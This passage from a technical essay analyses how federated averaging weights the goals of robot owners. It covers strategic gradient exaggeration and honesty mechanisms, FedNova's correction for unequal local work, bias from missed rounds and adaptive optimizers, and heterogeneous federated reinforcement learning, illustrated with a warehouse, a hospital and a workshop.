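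Owners can also exaggerate the update itself. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, calculate the effect when $N$ participants with equal weights each want the result close to their own value. One that multiplies its gradients by $a$ shrinks its distance from the final result to

$$\frac{N}{a+N-1}$$

of what it would have been. With equal weights the three owners settle on 0.83 meters. If the hospital triples its gradients, its distance from 1.5 meters shrinks to three fifths, and the result is 1.10 meters. The warehouse and the workshop, which wanted 0.4 and 0.6, are both worse off.

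The hospital can do this without wishing anyone harm. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that clients who care only about their own accuracy have reason to exaggerate their updates whenever their data differ enough. If everyone does it, the exaggerations partly cancel, but with many clients the resulting model is noisier and less accurate for all of them.

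Competitors also have a reason to make the shared model worse. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies players who gain when their own error is low and others' errors are high. A player can add noise to its update and then subtract that noise from the average it receives, so only the others get a worse model. As long as the others give the average any weight, adding more noise always benefits that player. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which all distortions stay finite, so without new rules the shared model becomes useless.

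### Making honesty worthwhile

A mechanism that prevents this must make honest reporting each owner's best choice and make joining better for owners than training alone. Ideally, it also pays out exactly what it collects. In a one-round version of the game, Dorner and colleagues achieve all three by fining players whose messages differ from the average. Player $i$ sends the message $m^i$ and pays $C\lVert m^i-\bar m\rVert^2$, where $\bar m$ is the average message, and the other players share the money. With three players, honesty is an equilibrium if $C$ is above 1/3, and joining is worthwhile if each player cares at least three quarters as much about its own error as about the others' errors. With ten players, caring about an eighth as much is enough to make joining worthwhile.

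Honest players pay nothing on average in this model because none of them knows in advance who will stand out, whereas the hospital knows that it will. In the clearance example with equal weights and $C=1$, an honest hospital would pay a net 0.32 (0.26 to the workshop and 0.06 to the warehouse) because it wants something different from the other two. Chakarov and colleagues designed their payment rule for clients with different data. Their analysis assumes that honest gradients have similar lengths but allows them to point in different directions. Honesty is then nearly a client's best choice. Chen and Wang do without a server and let neighbors in a network pay one another. They prove that, at least when the losses are convex, the total an owner can gain by cheating stays finite however long training runs.

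Other mechanisms check reports against one another. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), clients report, for example, whether a given parameter should go up or down, and their payments depend on these reports. This treats the best direction as a fact that every honest client observes with some noise. But the warehouse and the hospital can honestly disagree because they want different things. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) allows for such differences by having clients report what their data look like and setting contributions and payments accordingly. It notes that, without seeing the data, it is difficult to check whether clients contribute what the plan requires.

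A hospital and a warehouse may not want to send each other money. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) proposes rewarding participants with data instead, so that those who submit better data receive more of everyone else's. But participants must hand over their data, which the three owners joined a federation to avoid. Dorner and colleagues propose that the server send a noisier average to any player whose update looks suspicious. They later found a gap in their original proof while trying to formalize the paper with a language model's help. The proof had overlooked that a player relying entirely on its own data loses nothing when the average gets noisier, so it could sabotage the others without penalty. The corrected theorem assumes that every player relies on the shared result at least a little. The warehouse comes closest to breaking that assumption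 because it has the most data.

### Who can afford to leave

The main objection to relying on exit is that it protects owners in proportion to their data. In the example above, the warehouse's error falls slightly when it leaves the full group. The workshop's more than doubles if it leaves, from 1.77 to 4. A threat to quit is only worth something if the others would miss the owner who makes it, and the full group would hardly miss the workshop. Without it, the warehouse's error would fall from 0.265 to 0.260, and the hospital's would rise by about 4%, from 1.565 to 1.629. (The workshop is in a stronger position when owners look for a single partner, because the warehouse and the hospital each do best in a pair with it.)

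The Reddit experiment points the same way. When Yu and colleagues retrained the model without the 7,377 users who had lost by joining, average accuracy for everyone else stayed almost exactly the same, at 20.0%. A server that cares about the average has little reason to win such clients back. (Three robot owners are a different matter if the one that leaves has 80% of the data.)

Methods designed to keep as many clients as possible can also give very little weight to the clients that are hardest to satisfy. In MaxFL, a client whose loss is 4 above its threshold gets about 7% of the weight of a client right at its threshold. Cho and colleagues intend this, because helping a client that is far from satisfied could lose the server several others. It also makes exaggeration less effective, since a client that reports a huge loss gets almost no weight. But an honest workshop with a terrible policy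 gets almost no weight either, whereas the q-fair method would have given it more.

Small owners can respond by partnering with each other, as the hospital and workshop do when the warehouse leaves. This works only if their sites are similar enough, and an owner with parts that nobody else handles may find no suitable partner.

Leaving also doesn't undo what an owner has already contributed. Stapp found, in the market for industrial robots, that there is no straightforward way to remove one site's data from a shared model. If the warehouse quits after a year, it can keep its future recordings to itself, but the rival logistics company still has the policy trained partly on the first year's recordings.

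## Does averaging pursue the objective the owners agreed on?

An owner that stays in a federation agrees that the server will minimize $\sum_k p_kF_k(\theta)$, with weights $p_k$ that everyone knows. For the warehouse, the hospital and the workshop, these are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The server multiplies each client's parameters by the agreed weight, but a client whose parameters move further during local training also shifts the average more. The effective weights can therefore differ a lot from the agreed ones, even if nobody exaggerates anything.

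### How far each client moves

We can answer this exactly for the one-parameter policy. As before, client $k$ has the loss $\tfrac12h_k(\theta-a_k)^2$, where $a_k$ is its preferred value and $h_k$ is the steepness. Each round, the client takes $H_k$ local steps of size $\eta$, with $\eta h_k$ below 1.

1. The gradient is $h_k(\theta_k-a_k)$, so each step multiplies the client's distance from $a_k$ by $1-\eta h_k$.
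2. After all its steps, the client has covered a fraction $s_k=1-(1-\eta h_k)^{H_k}$ of the way to its own optimum. It sends back $\theta+s_k(a_k-\theta)$.
3. The server's average is $\theta+\sum_kp_ks_k(a_k-\theta)$.
4. The policy stops changing when that sum is zero, which happens at

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_kp_ks_ka_k}{\sum_kp_ks_k}.$$

The operating weight is therefore $p_ks_k$, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

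If two owners have equal agreed weights, goals of 0 and 1, and losses of steepness 1, their average loss is lowest at 0.5. But suppose the step size is 0.1 and the second owner takes ten local steps per round while the first takes one, perhaps only because the second has a faster computer. The first then moves 10% of the way to its goal each round and the second moves 65%, so the averaged policy settles at about 0.87.

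If both owners take the same number of steps but the second owner's loss is four times as steep, like the hospital's in the earlier example, the average loss is lowest at 0.8. With one local step per round, the owners move 10% and 40% of the way to their own optima, and the policy settles at 0.8. With twenty, they move 88% and nearly 100% of the way, and it settles at about 0.53. More local steps reduce the extra influence that a steeper loss gives an owner, as they did for the hospital. Smaller steps weaken this effect. At a step size of 0.001, twenty local steps give 0.795, but each round makes much less progress.

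### Unequal local work

Clients often take unequal numbers of steps because FedAvg usually sets the number of passes over the data, and a pass over more data takes more steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that a client with $n_k$ samples takes roughly $En_k/B$ steps for $E$ passes in batches of $B$ samples. A large dataset therefore counts twice, in the aggregation weight and in the number of steps.

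With one pass and batches of 50, the warehouse takes 160 steps per round, the hospital 30 and the workshop 10. If their losses are equally steep and the steps are very small, $s_k$ is nearly proportional to the number of steps, so the operating weights become 96.2%, 3.4% and 0.4%, and the clearance falls from 0.575 meters to 0.44. With a step size of 0.1, the clearance would be 0.57 meters, because the warehouse and the hospital would both get close to their own optimum in every round. The step size therefore affects how much influence the hospital has.

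Wang, Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth losses, including those of many neural networks. They call the problem objective inconsistency: training converges, but to a point where the gradient of $\sum_kw_kF_k$ is zero instead of that of $\sum_kp_kF_k$. The operating weights are

$$w_k=\frac{p_kA_k}{\sum_jp_jA_j},$$

where $A_k$ adds up the coefficients that the client's optimizer gives to its gradients over a round. In plain gradient descent every gradient counts once, so $A_k=H_k$ and the operating weight is proportional to $p_kH_k$.

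Other optimizers change the ratio. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, so early gradients count several times. With a momentum factor of 0.9, a client that takes ten steps has an $A_k$ about 41 times that of a client that takes one. FedProx's penalty lowers the ratio. If its strength $\mu$ times the step size is 0.1, the ratio is 6.5, and a stronger penalty brings it closer to 1.

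The mismatch leaves an error that more rounds can't remove. Wang, Liu and colleagues bound the remaining squared gradient of the agreed objective by a term that shrinks with training plus $2\chi^2\kappa^2$, where

$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(p_k-w_k)^2}{w_k}$$

measures how far the weights are off and $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. They also construct a case in which an error of this order really does remain. Because of the division by $w_k$, the bound is especially large when a client's operating weight falls far below its agreed one, as the workshop's does here. If all clients had the same loss function, $\kappa^2$ would be zero and unequal work would do no harm.

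Their remedy is FedNova, short for federated normalized averaging. With plain gradient descent, the server divides each client's change by the number of steps behind it, averages the results with the agreed weights, and scales the average back up:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\Big(\sum_jp_jH_j\Big)\sum_kp_k\frac{\theta_k-\theta}{H_k}.$$

In the example with one and ten local steps, FedNova settles at 0.39, which is below 0.5 but closer to it than FedAvg's 0.87. The second owner's steps get shorter as it nears its goal, so dividing its total movement by ten overcorrects. With a step size of 0.01, the result is 0.49. The proof that FedNova converges to the agreed objective also relies on small steps.

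Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients that held very different mixes of images. In one setting, every client made two passes over its data per round, so clients took between 16 and 408 steps. In the other, each client made a random number of passes, from two to five. The table gives test accuracy with FedAvg's weighting and then with FedNova's.

| Local optimizer | Two passes | Two to five passes |
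|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 60.7% → 66.3% | 64.2% → 73.2% |
| Momentum | 65.3% → 73.3% | 70.4% → 77.1% |
| FedProx penalty | 60.4% → 69.9% | 63.7% → 73.4% |
| SCAFFOLD correction | not tested | 74.7% → 74.7% |

These results are some of the best evidence for correcting the average. The gains of 6 to 10 points in the first three rows required no new data or change to the agreed objective. SCAFFOLD alone did about as well, and combining SCAFFOLD, FedNova and momentum brought accuracy to 79.2%. But the scores are averages on image data, so they don't show whether the clients with few steps gained the most.

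FedNova also does not correct the other distortion. When two owners take twenty steps each and one loss is four times as steep, dividing both changes by twenty leaves the policy at 0.53. SCAFFOLD's correction would restore it to 0.8, but SCAFFOLD and similar methods assume that all owners take the same number of steps. In a simulation by Wang, Liu and colleagues, one of these methods, VRLSGD, diverged when clients took a random number of steps in each round.

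### Clients that miss rounds

A hospital may let its robots upload only at night, and any site can lose its connection. If the server averages whatever arrives, owners whose robots upload more often have more influence. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two clients whose goals are 0 and 100. The agreed answer is 50, but FedAvg gives a different answer for most combinations of the clients' availability.

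For example, suppose the first client takes part in 90% of rounds and the second in 30%. The average settles at about 18, below the 25 you would expect from the second client taking part a third as often. This is because the second client nearly always shares its rounds with the first, while the first usually has the round to itself.

Availability that changes over time may cause further damage even if it changes in the same way for everyone. Xiang and colleagues had 100 clients classify photos of house numbers while their chance of taking part rose and fell. Larger swings lowered accuracy by more than 10%, but they also reduced average availability from 9% to 5%, so some of the loss may come from having fewer clients per round.

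The textbook correction is to divide each update by the probability that it arrives. Sun and Tao give the aggregate as

$$\sum_{k\ \text{present}}\frac{p_ku_k}{\pi_k},$$

where $u_k$ is the client's update and $\pi_k$ is its chance of being included. In the example, the second client's updates would count 3.3 times and the first client's 1.1 times, which brings the expected result back to 50. The drawback is noise. A single odd update from a client that rarely appears now moves the policy a lot.

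Some owners never join. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) multiplies the chance that a client enrolls by the chance that an enrolled client takes part in a given round to get the client's overall chance of inclusion. Suppose a robot vendor wants one policy for all its customers, but only 20% of small workshops agree to join. If those workshops take part in half the rounds, a workshop's overall chance of inclusion is 10%, so its updates should be weighted by 10. A server that corrected only for missed rounds would weight them by 2 and optimize for only the customers that joined.

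This works only if the workshops that join resemble the ones that don't, once the vendor has accounted for what it knows about them. If one kind of site never joins, no weight can represent it. Morishita also proves that errors in the estimated probabilities leave a permanent bias, and the bound on that bias grows with the square of the error and with how much the clients' gradients differ. The experiments use synthetic data, for which the right answer is known.

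The effects of missed rounds and unequal work multiply. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling*, show that with plain gradient descent and a fixed divisor at the server, a client's operating weight is proportional to its agreed weight, times the chance that its update gets through, times its number of local steps. If 99% of the warehouse's uploads arrive after 20 steps each, and 70% of the hospital's arrive after 5, the ratio of the warehouse's weight to the hospital's is 5.7 times what the owners agreed. FedNova would remove only the part due to steps, while methods that correct for missed rounds remove only the part due to delivery. Weng and colleagues address both by changing how often the server picks each client.

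Some systems have no rounds and update the shared policy whenever a client reports. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) points out that faster clients' data and objectives then influence the policy more. *CoASFL* (2026) isolates this effect in an image classifier that clients and server train jointly, by varying how often each client contributed while holding the model, the data batches and each client's update fixed. The same imbalance changed the direction of the resulting update nearly twice as much when the clients' data differed as when they all had the same mix of data. Among the three robot owners, the warehouse probably has the best computers and network, so it would gain influence that nobody agreed to give it.

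### Optimizers that rescale updates

The robot clients in *FedDRMan* trained with AdamW, a widely used optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. This speeds up training when some parameters have much smaller gradients than others, but it can also erase the difference between an owner that cares a lot and one that cares a little.

For the two owners with goals of 0 and 1 and steepness of 1 and 4, the average loss is lowest at 0.8, where their gradients of 0.8 and −0.8 cancel. If each client first divides its gradient by its own steepness, the server receives 0.8 and −0.2. These don't cancel, so the policy moves away from the agreed optimum and settles at 0.5. This happens even with a single local step per round and at any step size, so client drift isn't the cause.

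Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) draw the same contrast in *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning*. When clients with bowl-shaped losses all take $H$ plain gradient steps, the distance from the agreed optimum is of order $\eta(H-1)$, which disappears as the steps shrink. When clients use adaptive optimizers locally, some distance can remain however small the steps. The paper also reports that adaptive optimizers often trained faster and reached higher accuracy on practical tasks, so an owner would have good reason to keep using them. It proposes corrections that allow this.

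Sun and Tao give an exact expression for the error. If $g_k$ is client $k$'s gradient, $P_k$ is the scale it applies, and bars mark weighted means, then

$$\sum_kp_kP_kg_k-\bar P\bar g=\sum_kp_k(P_k-\bar P)(g_k-\bar g).$$

The right-hand side is a covariance. It is zero if all clients use the same scale, and large if the clients that shrink their gradients most also have gradients that point in a particular direction.

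Sun and Tao tested this on 20 random problems, each with 12 clients whose steepness ranged from a quarter to four. Each client took one exact step per round, so there was no drift. After 100 rounds with purely local scaling, 45% of the initial gap to the lowest average loss remained, though the figure varied widely between problems. Replacing half of the local scaling with a shared scale cut this to 5.9%, and replacing all of it closed the gap. When every client had the same steepness, no gap remained under any scaling. This is unusually clear causal evidence, although they designed the problem to expose the effect.

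Results with real networks are less clear-cut. FedLADA, one of the methods that Sun and Tao review, blends each client's adaptive direction with a shared direction from the previous round. On Tiny-ImageNet, an image benchmark, accuracy was 34.1% with only the local direction, 41.9% when the local direction made up 5% of the blend, and 29.5% when it made up 1%. At 1%, clients mostly repeat the previous round's direction, which may already be out of date. On CIFAR-10, purely local scaling reached 98% accuracy on the training data in 575 rounds, while FedLADA took 765, but only FedLADA reached the 84% target on the test data.

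### What an exact average still dilutes

These corrections all bring the policy closer to the minimum of $\sum_kp_kF_k$, but that minimum can still be bad for an owner whose goals no other owner shares, as with the hospital's clearance.

*FedDRMan* includes a short calculation of what averaging does to such goals. Split each client's update into a part $C$ that all clients share and a part $U_k$ of its own. The average is

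$$\sum_kp_k(C+U_k)=C+\sum_kp_kU_k .$$

The weights add up to one, so the shared part passes through intact. If the clients' own parts point in unrelated (orthogonal) directions and all have size $B$, the size of their average follows from Pythagoras's theorem:

$$\Big\lVert\sum_kp_kU_k\Big\rVert=B\sqrt{\sum_kp_k^2}=\frac{B}{\sqrt{K_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_kp_k^2}.$$

$K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of clients. With 16 equal owners it is 16, so averaging the owner-specific parts gives a result a quarter the size of one owner's part. That result is spread over 16 directions, and each owner's part keeps only a sixteenth of its original size.

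With unequal weights, the total can be misleading. The effective number of owners among the warehouse, the hospital and the workshop is only 1.5, and their own parts combined are 82% of the size of a single owner's part. Nearly all of that comes from the warehouse, while the hospital's direction keeps 15% of its size and the workshop's keeps 5%.

Owners who share a goal lose less of their updates to averaging. If four of the 16 push in the same direction, their shared update keeps a quarter of its size, or all of it if the server averages those four separately. *FedDRMan* groups clients for this reason. The same reasoning fits the finding that FedAvg did well within one suite of robot tasks but nearly failed when it combined suites. Dilution can't fully explain that failure, though, because with two equally weighted groups, each group's direction should keep half of its size, yet success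 on one of the suites fell to zero. A network can lose a skill completely when its parameters move only half as far as they should, because its output doesn't change in proportion to them. Updates in opposite directions can also cancel entirely, which the calculation for unrelated directions leaves out.

A goal diluted in one round can still survive if training runs long enough, because its owner pushes in the same direction again every round. The long-run result also depends on the other owners. For example, one of 16 equal owners might want a parameter that starts at 0 to be 1, while the other 15 don't care about it. If every owner takes ten local steps of size 0.1 per round, the averaged parameter covers about 4% of the remaining distance per round and reaches 0.87 after 50 rounds. The owner training alone would get there in two.

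The parameter stops at one sixteenth if the other owners all want it to stay at 0 and care just as much. Even when each of the other losses is only a tenth as steep, FedAvg settles at 0.31, and the true minimum of the average loss is at 0.40. Drift correction can recover the difference between 0.31 and 0.40, but not the remaining 0.60, which comes from the agreed objective itself.

Correction can even hurt the owner with the rare goal. If the other 15 losses are four times as steep as that owner's, FedAvg with twenty local steps settles at 0.055, because long local training reduces the effect of the difference in steepness. An exact optimizer would account for the full difference and settle at 0.016.

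## Do the owners' goals conflict, or only their circumstances?

In the last example, one owner wanted a parameter at 1 and the others wanted it at 0, so no single value could satisfy them all. But a real policy responds to what the robot observes, so it can act one way in the warehouse and another in the hospital. Two owners' goals conflict only where the policy can't distinguish their situations.

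Suppose the warehouse and the hospital have equal weights, and the policy sets the clearance to $b+cx$ meters. The input $x$ is 1 if the camera detects something found only in the hospital, such as handrails, and 0 otherwise. The shared policy starts at 0.4 meters everywhere ($b=0.4$, $c=0$), and each client trains to its own optimum in every round. In the first round, the hospital's copy raises $b$ and $c$ equally, because raising either one increases its clearance. The averaged policy then keeps 0.68 meters in the warehouse and 0.95 in the hospital. After 20 rounds the distances are 0.42 and 1.48, and they eventually reach the 0.4 and 1.5 that the two owners want. Without $x$, the policy stays at 0.95 meters in both buildings, however long training runs.

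The same input can call for different actions even when the owners want the same thing. Say both want their robots to stop just before a doorway, but the warehouse has rough concrete and the hospital has polished vinyl. If the camera can't pick up the difference, the same image calls for braking at different moments. (Arms with different calibrations, like those in Duan and colleagues' study, can have the same problem.)

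### When only the rewards differ

The simplest case of conflicting goals is one in which every site responds to the robot in the same way and all trips start from the same distribution of places. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, show that this reduces to an ordinary problem with a single owner. Any given policy produces the same distribution of states and actions at every site, so the average over owners can move inside the expectation:

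$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_k(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \bar R=\sum_kp_kR_k .$$

The proof uses equal weights, but the same step works for any weights. Federated training then has the same objective as training one robot on the average reward $\bar R$. Such a problem always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, so neither randomness nor memory can raise the average.

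Suppose the warehouse and the hospital score three speeds like this, with equal weights:

| Speed | Warehouse | Hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The middle speed wins, and each owner gets 60% of what it could have had alone. If the middle speed were worth only 4 to each owner, fast and slow would tie at 5. With weights of 51% and 49%, fast would then win by 5.1 to 4.9, and the hospital would get nothing.

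A small change in the weights can therefore eliminate a compromise, and even a good compromise depends on the weights. If the middle speed is worth 6, fast still wins once the warehouse has more than 60% of the weight. The warehouse has 84% of the two owners' data, so fast wins with a score of 8.4 when the owners are weighted by data.

Flipping a coin between fast and slow before each trip would give each owner 5 on average, while a middle speed would give each only 4. With equal weights, the coin flip's average reward is no higher than that of always driving fast. A rule that protects the worst-off owner would rank the coin flip strictly higher, so the best policy under that rule can be random even when all sites respond alike.

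The units of the rewards also matter, as they do for rules that protect the worst-off client. If the warehouse multiplies its rewards by 100, the same behavior is still best for it when it trains alone, but in the average fast scores 500, middle 303 and slow 5. Any multiplier above 1.5 is enough for fast to beat a middle speed worth 6. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing here, because it raises all three scores equally.

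A server could require every reward to lie between 0 and 1, as many theoretical papers assume. But an owner whose rewards range only from 0 to 0.1 would have a tenth of the influence of one that uses the full range. Rescaling every owner's rewards to the full range avoids this but gives an owner that barely cares about speed as much influence as one for which speed is critical.

### When the sites respond differently

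Two owners can have the same goal but different buildings. Labbi and colleagues construct an example with two sites, which we can picture as a door that must be pushed at one site and pulled at the other. The robot can't see which kind of door it faces. Once through, it earns 10 points per step, with a discount factor of 0.9.

1. If the shared policy always pushes, one robot gets through at once and collects a return of 90. The other stays outside forever and gets 0, so the average is 45. Always pulling gives the same average.
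2. If the policy flips a coin at every step, each robot gets through after two tries on average. Both owners then expect a return of about 82. (The paper's printed formula gives about 74, but its own transition probabilities give 82, and the conclusion is the same.)
3. If the policy remembers what it has tried, it can push first and pull if that fails. The returns are 90 and 81, for an average of 85.5.

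A single robot in a known environment never needs to act at random to maximize its expected return. Labbi and colleagues prove that a federation's best shared policy may have to act at random, and that a policy with memory can do better. In a separate example that shows the benefit of memory, the robots at two sites reach the same state at different times. A policy that keeps track of time gets an average return of 9.36, compared with at most 9.0 for any policy without memory.

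Memory helps because a failed push is evidence about which site the robot is in. When only the rewards differ, memory doesn't help, because the robot sees the same things happen at both sites. It can learn that a floor is slippery by skidding, but it can't learn by driving around that the hospital values clearance, so someone has to put that information into the policy's input.

Labbi and colleagues consider policies that use the whole history too complex for practical use and recommend random ones as a compromise. They tested this on two tiny problems in which different sites required opposite actions. Their two methods, which can learn random policies, did better than federated Q-learning, which picks a single best action in each state. Choosing at random is fine for opening a door, but a hospital won't want a robot that brakes early or late at random. Policies with a shorter memory may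 be a better option for robots, since some robot policies, like those merged by FLEET-MERGE, are already recurrent.

### Owners who disagree about the facts

Owners can also differ in what they believe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies a robot that serves several people or organizations, called principals, whose predictions differ. In the main example, Alice and Bob's robot will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

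If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it's green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. Both prefer the second policy before they see the cake, although one of them will get none. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their values after seeing the cake can't follow that policy, because the color doesn't change how much either of them values cake.

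Critch and Russell characterize every Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy can improve on for one principal without making it worse for another. At time $t$, such a policy gives principal $k$ a weight proportional to

$$w_k\,P_k(o_1,\dots,o_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

where $w_k$ is a starting weight and $P_k$ is the probability that principal $k$'s own model gave to what the robot has observed, given its actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake shifts them to nine to one in Alice's favor. When the principals share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed. This is the older result of the economist John Harsanyi, and it matches the fixed weights in the average-reward problem.

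The same formula describes the best policy with memory for the robot at the door, where $P_k$ is the probability of the robot's observations if it is at site $k$. A failed push has probability zero at the site where pushing works, so all the weight moves to the other site and the robot pulls. The formulas match because Critch and Russell treat the principals' models as separate worlds and choose one at the start by flipping a weighted coin, and a federation's average objective has the same form, with sites in place of worlds.

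This shift is harmless for the federation, since a robot in the hospital is only detecting that it is in the hospital. When two owners share one robot, though, the shift comes at the expense of the owner who predicted badly. The result assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and a deal of this kind works only if the loser honors it afterward. FedAvg has no mechanism for such a deal, because clients don't submit predictions and the weights don't depend on whose predictions turn out right.

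### What the server actually averages

The argument about the average reward applies to averaging the owners' objectives. FedAvg instead averages their policy parameters, and the resulting policy can be worse for every owner than any policy that maximizes the average objective.

In the earlier case, one copy passes a person on the left, the other passes on the right, and their average steers into the person. Suppose passing on the left is worth 10 to the warehouse and 8 to the hospital, passing on the right is worth 8 to the warehouse and 10 to the hospital, and driving straight ahead is worth −100 to both. The average reward is then 9 for passing on either side and −100 for driving straight ahead, so a policy that maximizes it goes left or right.

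A policy that outputs probabilities can fail in the same way. Many networks compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Suppose the warehouse's copy has scores of 4, 0 and −4 for left, straight and right, and the hospital's has −4, 0 and 4. Each copy drives straight 1.8% of the time. The averaged scores are all zero, so the averaged policy drives straight a third of the time. Averaging the probabilities instead would keep it at 1.8%. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) proposes an algorithm that does this, but only for problems small enough to store every probability in a table. Further local training would make driving straight unlikely again, since both owners penalize it, but a robot that uses the averaged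 policy before then could hit someone.

*Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* describes a related problem called mean-smearing. It affects critics, the networks that guide a policy's training by predicting how well the robot will do. A distributional critic predicts the whole spread of possible returns. Suppose one site's robot collides in a tenth of its trips, for a return of −100, and gets 10 otherwise, while the other site's robot always gets 10. If averaging the critics' parameters works roughly like averaging their predictions rank by rank, the merged critic predicts −45 for the worst tenth of trips. That is too optimistic for the first site and too pessimistic for the second, and no trip at either site returns −45.

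The paper demonstrates the effect in a simple one-step problem, where averaged critics predicted peaks that no client's own returns had and understated the worst outcomes. It then tests two remedies. The first gives extra weight to the worst outcomes when training the policy. The second also has each client combine its own recent predictions into a cautious reference and limit how far its next critic can move from it. The tests used six simulated warehouses and five highway settings, with 30 training runs each.

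| Training | Catastrophes, warehouse | Return, warehouse | Accidents, highway | Return, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.2% | 483 | 81.1% | 23.2 |
| Averaged critics | 2.4% | 555 | 73.6% | 27.8 |
| With extra weight on bad outcomes | 2.0% | 545 | 67.8% | 30.2 |
| With anchoring as well | 1.7% | 436 | 65.3% | 31.2 |

Plain averaging made robots safer than training alone in both tests, so any harm from smearing was smaller than the benefit of shared experience. Anchoring reduced catastrophes a little further but lowered the return by a fifth in the warehouse. On the highway it lowered accidents by 2.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 6.6 between runs. Each client kept its own policy throughout, so these results don't show how much damage smearing does when the policies themselves are averaged. The warehouse clients differed in both their penalties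 and their layouts, so that test can't separate the effect of different goals from the effect of different circumstances.

### How error grows with the differences

Theorists have tried to bound what a shared policy loses as sites become less alike. Jin and colleagues gave some of the first results, for sites that share a reward function but have different transition probabilities. They compare the real sites with an imaginary environment whose transition probabilities are the average of all the real ones. For any policy, the average return over the real sites differs from its return in the imaginary one by at most

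$$\frac{\gamma\,\kappa_1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\kappa_1$ measures how far the sites' transition probabilities lie from their average. With $\gamma=0.9$ this is $90\kappa_1$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only when $\kappa_1$ is below about 0.11.

Their algorithm QAvg, which averages the clients' estimates of how good each action is, converges to the best policy for the imaginary environment. In the door example, that is an environment in which either action opens the door half of the time. QAvg would rate pushing and pulling equally, at about 82, and choose one of them. The real average is then 45. (The door is also a counterexample to one of the paper's lemmas, which says that a policy's average return over the real sites is never below its return in the imaginary environment. The bound on the difference still holds.)

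Jin and colleagues also show that the best shared policy can depend on where the robots start, which isn't true for a single robot in one environment. The robots that reach a given place come from a mix of sites, and changing the starting points changes that mix. If the hospital moved its charging stations, the best shared action at a crossing could change for the warehouse too.

Zhang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*, allowed rewards to differ as well. Their algorithm, FedSARSA, estimates the value of the actions its current policy takes and then shifts the policy toward the better ones. They prove that the distance between any two owners' best parameters is at most

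$$\frac{R\,\epsilon_r+H\sigma\,\epsilon_p}{w},$$

where $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ are the largest differences in rewards and transition probabilities, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $H$, $\sigma$ and $w$ are constants of the problem. The shared parameters end up within a radius of order $\epsilon_r+\epsilon_p$ of every owner's optimum, apart from an error due to noise that shrinks as more owners join. An owner can start there and fine-tune on its own data. This is a good argument for joining when the sites are similar, but Zhang and colleagues warn that collaboration can become counterproductive when they aren't.

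In that analysis, an error due to heterogeneity remained even with a single local step per round. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* removed it by finding the point where FedSARSA settles, which is not the optimum of an averaged environment. The algorithm can get as close to this point as desired if its step size is small enough. The error caused by local training disappears with one local step per round. It also disappears if all sites have the same transition probabilities, even when their rewards differ. In simulations with two small random environments, this error was small with 100 local steps per round and large with 10,000.

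The new analysis doesn't improve the shared policy for any particular owner. The algorithm can still converge to a policy some distance from that owner's optimum, and the bound on this distance grows with both $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$. If only the rewards differ, the algorithm finds exactly the policy it is designed to find, so local training isn't the reason that policy may suit an owner poorly.

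Labbi and colleagues' bounds for another method, which adjusts the policy directly, combine the two kinds of loss. They compare the shared policy with the owners' average return if each used its own best policy. In the example with three speeds, separate policies would earn each owner 10 and the best shared one earns 6, so no algorithm could close this gap of 4. The bounds on the remaining error also contain high powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In one case, the term for differences in transition probabilities has the highest, a third power, which equals 1,000 when $\gamma=0.9$.

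These are all worst-case bounds. Each $\epsilon$ is the largest difference at any state and action, so one unusual stairwell can make two otherwise identical buildings count as very different. An owner would need to know a lot about the other sites to use these bounds to decide whether to join.

### Telling the policy where it is

The input $x$ in the first example removed the conflict because it revealed the site. Camera images often reveal the site incidentally, since a hospital corridor rarely looks like a warehouse aisle. But such cues are unreliable. A robot that has learned to keep its distance wherever there are handrails may pass too close in a ward without them, and slow down for no reason in a warehouse that has them.

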